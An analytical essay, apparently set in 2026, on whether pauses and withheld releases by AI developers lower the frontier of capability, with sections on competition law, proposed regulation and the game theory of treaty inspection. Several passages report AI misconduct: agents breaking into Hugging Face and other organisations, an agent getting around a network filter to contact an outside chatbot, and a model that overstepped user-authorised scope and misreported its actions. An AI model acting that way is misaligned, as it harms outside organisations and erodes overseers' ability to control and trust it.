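Chinese developers took longer. In October, about six months after the restricted launch, Anthropic said that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Constantin. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and the company has been pressing for tighter controls on Chinese developers, but the six-month gap is close to the average lag that independent testers have measured. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so no developer can now restrict that level of ability by withholding its own model.

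Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic probably did lose sales. For four months customers who wanted the best model could not buy it, and for the last six weeks they could buy GPT-5.5. It is less clear that Anthropic gave up any lead in building stronger systems, because a developer can still use a model it withholds from sale. The delay may even have freed chips that would otherwise have served customers. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had enough chips to sell Mythos widely in February, and a delay for lack of chips would not count as restraint.

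Anthropic did not choose every interruption. A government directive took Fable 5 off sale within days of its June launch, as *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions in passing. That withdrawal was an effect of law rather than restraint.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Both companies then paused some of their work.

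Anthropic stopped letting outsiders run hacking tests on its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier practice tasks in its reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks, and halted new product features. Each team had to meet set security criteria.

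These measures had no effect that outsiders could see. Anthropic disclosed them on 31 August, when most of the reinforcement learning had already resumed, and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. The model might have come out earlier or been stronger without the pause, but only Anthropic could know. A developer can therefore pause part of its training for weeks without its rivals finding out, so they can't respond to the pause.

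OpenAI announced its own pause on 18 August. Sam Altman attributed it to "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, in an interview for *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company spent two weeks without the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It began to roll out GPT-6 Astra six days later. Six days is hardly enough for a run of that size to shape a release, so the delay probably affected a later model.

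The new monitoring may have set OpenAI back more than the two-week pause did, because the monitoring continues. But Heath reports that only the work OpenAI monitors needs the extra 20 per cent of computing, so research slows by less than the 10 per cent it would if OpenAI monitored everything.

Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, calling such changes of pace a good first step. He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by others, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

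### OpenAI's autumn and the model it never released

In September, OpenAI announced the broadest pause in the table, covering the use of finished models as well as the development of new ones. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The pause did not apply to OpenAI's less capable models.

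On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised, or at telling them what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that training had "only recently" resumed, after OpenAI cut off its models' internet access. The report calls the pause brief. It began by 25 September, so it can't have lasted more than about seven and a half weeks.

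Rivals released several strong models in that time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had already drawn level with GPT-6 Astra on 30 September, on the old version of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. On the version in use since late October, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and the leading models were these:

| Model | Developer | Date (2026) | Score | Rank at the time | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
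| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 27 October (new index) | 58 | First | Public |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 28 October | 59 | First | Selected users |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 65 | First | Public |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 62 | Second | Public |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | 61 | Third | Public |

First place changed hands twice in two weeks, and OpenAI did not hold it either time. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) notes that Google had given only selected users access to Carbon, so Carbon raised the frontier more clearly than the capability level of released models.

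Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored. If its score fell between its predecessor's 57 and its successor's 62, Carbon came close to its level on 28 October, and the general public got a stronger model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. In that case, OpenAI's decision to shelve the model kept that level of capability from the public for at most 39 days, counting from the earliest possible October release. The public may have waited longer if the model was stronger than GPT-6.2 Astra, which would be surprising but is possible, since OpenAI shelved it for its behaviour.

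Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not change the frontier level, because the model existed whether or not OpenAI sold it. The training pause could have changed it, but within eight weeks of starting the pause OpenAI produced GPT-6.2 Astra, which was five points stronger than its predecessor. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it OpenAI's "new frontier model." OpenAI probably did most of the work on that model before the pause, so any lost progress would show up in the next one, which OpenAI had not released by December.

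OpenAI paused for weeks and dropped a finished flagship, yet was only three points behind the leader in mid-November. Bloomberg also reported OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was back in second place within two months, so it didn't lose its position by pausing, though its rivals' pauses may have helped.

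### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The aims were to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model.

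The same essay mentions other kinds of restraint, which explains the confusion. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing, but it did not name the models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* pointed out that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including new versions of Fable and Mythos. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to research stronger ones.

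By a rough estimate, that wait would slow the company's research only slightly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks apart, so a 14-day wait would cover about a fifth of the time between two such models. If the newer model made research 20 per cent faster, the company would lose about 3 per cent of the progress it would otherwise have made in the interval. Both the 20 per cent and the ten weeks are illustrative, but the loss stays small for any modest gain in speed.

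The six-week delay is the larger step. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. The comparison is fair because, since early 2024, the typical leading model has stayed on top of Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks.

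By mid-November Anthropic's nearest rivals were already close. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's leading model at the time was Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index until 28 October, and Fable 5.2 led it on 18 November, when Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third, four points behind. On Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, Neon scored 59 and both Anthropic models scored 58. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims first place on the basis of this virtual tie. Google had therefore reached Anthropic's level at programming before Anthropic announced any delay.

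Neon is not evidence of who benefited from the delay, however, because Google finished it before Amodei's announcement and must have begun it months earlier. The delay will first affect the frontier when the postponed model would otherwise have appeared. Epoch AI estimates that training takes three months, so a run begun in mid-November would have finished in mid-February at the earliest, and one begun in January would finish around April. Any effect on the frontier would fall between those dates, too late to appear in a December 2026 ranking.

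OpenAI gained five points on the Intelligence Index in the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, it would close the three-point gap to Fable 5.2 in about 45 days, nearly the length of Anthropic's delay. If Anthropic's next model would have led by a similar margin, OpenAI would reach that model's level at about the same time as Anthropic. The delay would then set the frontier back by about six weeks, and a longer delay by Anthropic alone would add little to that. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because index points are not equal steps and the pace is based on a single pair of releases.

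Anthropic also kept working. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale internal research continues. The company had also moved dozens of people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was raising the number to well over 100, according to the article. Those transfers take time away from research, which a delay in name only would not do. Two commenters under StanislavKrym's post discussed whether the pause was real, though neither can check. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The other thought a fake pause would be too risky because an employee would expose it.

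Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when investors could punish it for slowing down. But it had just raised $81 billion and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), had released its new top models only three weeks earlier. A company with new funding and the leading model can delay for six weeks more easily than one in third place.

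Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This differs from the maximum rule. If he is right, a leader that slows down also takes some pressure off its rivals. He has an interest in the first half of the claim, since it justifies Anthropic's place at the front. The second half is more credible because it counts against the company. But he measures neither effect, and in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable".

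### Why none of these is a clean experiment

Measuring how one developer's restraint affects the frontier level requires knowing where the frontier would have been without it. The nearest practical substitute would be a case in which one developer stopped all capability research on a known date for a known period, its rivals carried on, and someone measured every company's best system on the same scale. None of the eight cases is close to meeting these conditions.

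Research usually continued when developers held back. Anthropic used Mythos internally during the 15 weeks, kept smaller experiments going in November and paused only some training environments in the summer. OpenAI's August pause covered one kind of training. Even in September, when it stopped nearly everything involving its most capable models, it could still have moved people and chips to other models or to planning the next run. A "pause" can therefore mean anything from a few suspended tests to an almost complete stop, and the effect on the frontier would vary with its scope.

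The rivals' models were also already under way. GPT-5.5, Fable 5.2 and Neon would have come out regardless of the pauses, because a large model takes longer to build than any of these training pauses lasted. The dates in the table therefore show how far ahead a developer was when it held back, but not whether its rivals then slowed down because they had less to learn from or sped up because they saw an opening. Testing either effect would require a leader to stop for longer than a rival needs to plan, train and release a model, which is most of a year. The longest training pause in 2026 lasted under eight weeks.

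OpenAI and Anthropic both held back within the same half-year, and their pauses overlapped with Google's release of four models in seven weeks. If the frontier turns out to have moved more slowly in early 2027, nobody will be able to tell how much of the slowdown came from OpenAI's pause, Anthropic's delay or ordinary variation, which is large enough to hide a six-week slip in a single release.

Developers also choose when to hold back, and they tend to do so after an embarrassing incident, as in July, or when they are ahead and a delay harms them least. The cases may therefore make restraint look less harmful than it would be for a company chosen at random, or for one that had to hold back for a year.

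It is just as hard to interpret when developers stop holding back. In each of the four delayed or cancelled releases, someone else released a comparable model before the cautious developer released its own or a successor. This fits the view that the boldest developer sets the capability level of released models. But a developer may also end a hold because a rival has released a similar model, since the withheld model then adds little danger. Anthropic gave nearly that explanation for releasing Claude in 2023. Without the rival, it might have waited longer. Because the length of a hold isn't fixed in advance, one can't simply compare it with the rival's release date to see how much of the hold was wasted.

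Most public information about the 2026 pauses comes from the companies that paused, and each had a reason to make its restraint look like a sacrifice. Their accounts may become easier to check. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, access to its models similar to an employee's. Those evaluators could say whether the pretraining run really waited until January and what the chips were used for in the meantime.

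## How restraint by some could lower the level

If every developer kept to its own level regardless of the others, only the one at the top could lower the frontier by holding back. Restraint by anyone else lowers it only by changing what rivals can build or decide to build. It may leave them less to copy, give them a reason to hold back too, or lead to laws and treaties that apply to everyone. Several of these effects would not constrain a company that has the chips and refuses to take part.

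### A leader that stops

When the leading developer stops, the frontier does not advance until another developer catches up. In Gan's main scenario, a leading country can pause for twelve months before the follower passes it. If it spends that year on safety research, the chance of a catastrophe is 29 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when both countries race. A joint pause of the same length lowers the chance to 27 per cent, so the leader can achieve almost all of the reduction by pausing alone.

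That result depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to build a system that surpasses human scientists can also end the danger from the other country's systems. If the follower's systems instead stay dangerous until the follower builds such a system too, the leader's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 per cent.

A leader can also lengthen its window. In the model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Developers try to slow this learning by withholding their models' outputs, but outputs leak. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers that offer Claude in China through foreign proxies, some of which sell their users' requests and the replies as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning offers limited protection. Researchers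 have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly.

The bigger problem is that no single company has a long lead. If Anthropic stopped and withdrew its models, followers could learn from OpenAI's or Google's instead.

### The companies of one country

American companies as a group have a much longer lead than the leading company has on its own. ChinaTalk examines two ways they could slow down. One is to limit research, by giving the companies less compute or barring them from using AI to automate AI research. The other is to lengthen release delays, so that the companies keep building but hold each new model back for more safety testing.

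ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States, instead of six or seven, if it had no American work to draw on. The estimate adds the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation to the measured gap. It assumes that America continues at full speed while China learns nothing from it. If America slowed down instead, China's dependence on American work would slow its progress too.

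Limits on research would shorten the American lead, but ChinaTalk thinks they probably wouldn't eliminate it. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute, so a company that gives up half its compute loses less than half its lead. By the institute's figures, a 16-fold advantage in compute corresponds to 13 months, so each halving takes away roughly 3.25 months. The remaining lead depends on whether copying saves China a fixed 6.5 months or always makes up half of the lag.

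| Share of their compute that American companies may use | Multiple of Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone (months) | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying halves the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

The last column is more plausible, since a follower has less to learn as it catches up. But by the same arithmetic, a one-time cut in compute does little to slow the frontier. Halving American compute sets the frontier back about three months, after which it advances as fast as before if compute keeps growing at the old rate.

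To slow the frontier for longer, a rule has to limit the growth of compute. Suppose the compute behind the best models grows fourfold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If a rule let American compute only double each year, the frontier would rise about 28 per cent more slowly. If China's compute kept growing fourfold, the American advantage would halve every year and disappear after four years. This stricter kind of limit slows the frontier more, but it also uses up the lead that makes it possible.

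Delaying releases has smaller drawbacks. Followers have to wait longer to copy new models, so the balance between the United States and China hardly changes, and companies keep advancing the frontier internally. ChinaTalk expects the American companies to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. That conclusion depends on the estimate of 13 to 14 months, which falls quickly if Chinese companies have more compute than the institute assumes. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might close the gap, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and doubts that China would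 push the frontier much further after catching up.

A slowdown across American companies still needs something to make them all take part.

### Promises that rivals can match

One company can go first and hope the rest follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help judge how models behave, including during training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI later made the same commitment.

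Although evaluators do not slow any company down themselves, they matter for the frontier because a company that will hold back only if its rivals do needs to know whether those rivals have held back. Fudenberg and Koh see the same use for evaluators.

Amodei thinks that companies copy each other's good practices because they compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but notes that applicants who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which could give rivals a false impression.

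OpenAI's pledge on evaluators supports Amodei's account, but the promise was fairly easy to copy, and neither company has fully kept it. According to thezvi, both let evaluators in but don't give them an employee's full access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Slowing down is a much greater sacrifice than admitting evaluators. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead explains that none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

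### What competition law allows

Companies could overcome that lack of confidence with a contract, but American law makes such a contract risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach known as the "rule of reason". They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause might be treated as one, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products.

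The risk depends on how the companies organise the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger and met preset safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions, and the table also includes a legal requirement for comparison.

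| Arrangement | What makes a company pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company acts alone | Its own judgement and public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs separately with the same auditor | The auditor's tests | Higher, because one company's failed test limits another's output |
| The companies sign a joint agreement | A failed test at any of them | Highest, because a court may condemn it outright |
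| A law requires the pause | A threshold in the law | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

To work, a joint pause also needs commitments, notification, checks and penalties, and each of these is evidence of an agreement. Safety may be no defence even where a court is willing to weigh benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause that prevents catastrophes, since most of the possible victims are not parties to any deal. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who do not have to follow federal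 enforcement policy.

Besides pauses, fear of competition law may also put companies off joint safety tests, sharing information and pooling resources, Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead favours a narrow exemption or, best of all, a law. He opposes a general exemption because a few companies already dominate the industry and could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

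### Binding rules

For now the United States has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

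The accord describes internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments in America notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, two words that government lawyers would strike from an enforceable agreement. The word "will" appears only where the signatories promise to meet regularly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

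Amodei welcomed the accord, but InfoCom reports that he also argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. His argument applies the maximum rule to safeguards, and he concludes that rules should be compulsory. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that outside testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the proposal, the government could then block a model's release.

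Amodei's November essay goes further because it covers what companies do before any release. In it he lists five principles, which InfoCom and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describe in detail.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic already does | Could it lower the frontier level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before release and before internal training or use | Has begun to assess internal training and use | Not by itself |
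| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block unsafe models | Tests its models before release | Only if the block covers internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Works with such evaluators | Not by itself |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model helps to build its successors | Plans to try a wait of 14 days | Yes |
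| Pacing | A possible block on training or use when capability passes set limits without better safeguards | Postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Yes |

A 14-day wait would lose a company about 3 per cent of its research progress, assuming it builds a new model every ten weeks and each one makes research 20 per cent faster. On the same assumptions, a 60-day wait would lose it 14 per cent and a 90-day wait 21 per cent. With a 90-day wait, the company's researchers would always work with a model at least one generation old. The loss would be greater if AI did more of the research.

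Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass a bill, but the White House could be unenthusiastic about it. Some critics find the proposals too weak, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Others doubt the details. For example, thezvi thinks xAI or Meta could easily satisfy a requirement to write risk reports without taking it seriously.

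In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, points out that when Amodei first proposed slowing the race, his company was leading it and preparing to sell its shares. A rule that held everybody at their current level would suit the leading company. Governments therefore have good reason to write the rules themselves, but Karpf's point does not weaken the case that binding rules would lower the frontier.

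Gan examines two rules that resemble Amodei's last two principles, a ceiling on monthly risk and a requirement that researchers work with an older model. Considering only the leading country, the ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older-model rule cuts it to 68 per cent. With an unrestrained foreign follower, the ceiling raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 97 per cent, and the older-model rule raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader late, when systems are already very capable, so the follower catches up and the world spends longer with two dangerous programmes. A rule that devotes 5 per cent of the leader's compute to capability research and 25 per cent to safety throughout spreads the delay more evenly and gives a 41 per cent chance of catastrophe.

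These results again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is about 99 per cent, so the ceiling makes no difference and using older models helps slightly. A foreign follower also limits how far a country can go by itself. If three racing developers adopted the common rule they would ideally choose, which gives 0.06 per cent of compute to capability research, the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

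### Agreements between countries

An agreement with the follower's government would remove this limit. Gan compares such an agreement to arms control, where each side complied only because it could check the other. Both countries would stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between them would stay the same. A 24-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent. The leader could not achieve this by pausing alone before the follower overtook it.

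But data centres keep growing during the pause, so the follower's catch-up time shrinks. Gan calls the catch-up time the agreement's clock, because it is also how long the other country has to discover cheating and respond.

To see when cooperation fails, Gan gives each outcome a value for each country. Joint restraint is worth 2.5 and an open race 1.0. Cheating is worth 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, and 1.0 if the other side finds out and restarts its own research. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of discovery is at least

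(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

Inspectors make discoveries at random, averaging m a month, so the chance that they discover cheating within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The countries need this chance to be about 32%, which requires m = 0.383/w. They must therefore pay for more inspection when the window is shorter. Each country pays 27 × m for inspection but gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing.

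| Month of the pause | Time to respond (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Cost to each country | Worth it for a gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window shrinks to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection. The date moves a great deal when Gan changes the terms:

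| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower must do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |

Shared safety research makes cooperation more valuable, which gives each country more reason to pay for inspections and less reason to cheat. The time available depends on how fast compute grows, so a treaty that also limited new data centres would give countries more of it.

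Cooperation ends sooner when rivals are closely matched. If the follower's own research runs at 42 per cent of the leader's pace, cooperation lasts only until month 2.5. Parrack estimated slightly more than half for a leading Chinese company, so on that estimate the agreement would hardly get started. Export controls that keep China short of chips would lengthen the period of cooperation, though they may also make its government less willing to sign.

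Gan chose the values to illustrate the argument and says that no evidence guides some of them. When Gan uses the scenario's own high risks instead, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, because at first a race is so dangerous that neither side would believe the other's threat to restart. Even with enough inspection to make cheating unattractive, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The useful result is the general trend that a pause gets harder to police the longer it lasts. The AI Futures Project's plan has the United States and China pause for five years from 2035, so that plan would need much cheaper inspection or a limit on chips.

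Governments have barely started on this. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei puts cooperation with authoritarian governments last of his three steps because compliance is so hard to verify, and he wants export controls to stay in place. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that such a coalition is not enough for risks on the scale he describes, and proposes a United Nations process on verification that draws on arms control.

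### Restraint as a signal

Some critics of Anthropic's position think that if the company paused alone, it could persuade governments to act, even if the pause had little direct effect on the frontier. They cite the restricted launch of Claude Mythos Preview, after which the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. They think the decision to withhold the model alarmed officials more than its abilities did. In their scenario, Anthropic would stop capability research for three months, put everything into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask its rivals to join. They argue that this would put great pressure on the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who have suggested that they would stop if everyone did.

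Sceptics reply that a company can make this gesture only once, because it loses ground if nobody follows. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. According to Karpf, Musk did respond favourably to Amodei's September essay, but that response doesn't commit his company to anything.

The autumn of 2026 offers a weak test. Within three weeks of Amodei's essay, the accord recommended outside audits for the whole industry. The timing is consistent with the essay having influenced the accord, but OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July had already frightened officials and would explain the accord just as well. The accord also set no limit on speed, which was the most demanding part of Amodei's proposal. Restraint seems to move governments towards inspection more easily than towards slowing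 down, but this is a guess based on a single autumn.

### Smaller companies

All these arrangements are costly for companies that are not at the frontier, because audits, risk reports and a team of evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. If they came to $50 million a year, an invented figure, they would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion and 10% from one with $500 million. Fewer companies could then afford to compete, which is the concentration that worries Felstead.

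A compute threshold, like the one in Amodei's June proposal, exempts small developers, but it also exempts anyone who uses little compute to match a capability level that others have already reached. A threshold set at the EU's 10^25 operations, for example, would cover xAI's Grok 4 but not Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which later scored slightly higher with far less compute. Compute thresholds work better at the frontier, because nobody has yet found a way to reach a new capability level with little compute.

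### A developer that will not join

It is hardest for restraint by some developers to lower the level when another developer has the chips to advance the frontier and does not intend to hold back. What stops that developer depends mostly on where it is.

| What others do | A developer in the United States | A developer in China |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company stops or withholds its models | Slows it a little | Slows it only if it cannot learn from other American companies |
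| All the other American companies slow down voluntarily | Slows it by up to about half | Slows it if it depends on American work |
| Rivals make conditional promises | Nothing, and it may release them from their promises | Nothing |
| The United States passes a binding law | Stops it | Reaches it only through chips and access to models |
| The two governments agree to pause | Stops it | Stops it, if its government enforces the agreement |
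| A company pauses as a signal | Nothing until a law follows | Nothing until an agreement follows |

The slowdown of about half is an upper limit. Suppose that five equal American developers share everything they learn and four of them stop. Research input falls to a fifth and, with Gan's exponent of one half, the frontier advances at 45 per cent of its old pace. If the fifth company had learned nothing from the others, it would continue at full speed. American companies keep much of their recent work secret, so the real pace is probably nearer to full speed. The fifth company might also rent the chips that the other four no longer used for research.

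Only a law or an enforced treaty can reliably restrain the most permissive developer. A Chinese developer is beyond American law, but at the end of 2026 it is also short of chips and still partly dependent on American models. Tighter limits on its access to both would lengthen the time before it could raise the frontier on its own. Amodei asks for such limits alongside his five principles. He wants to end sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, block remote use of data centres from China, and strengthen measures against distillation.
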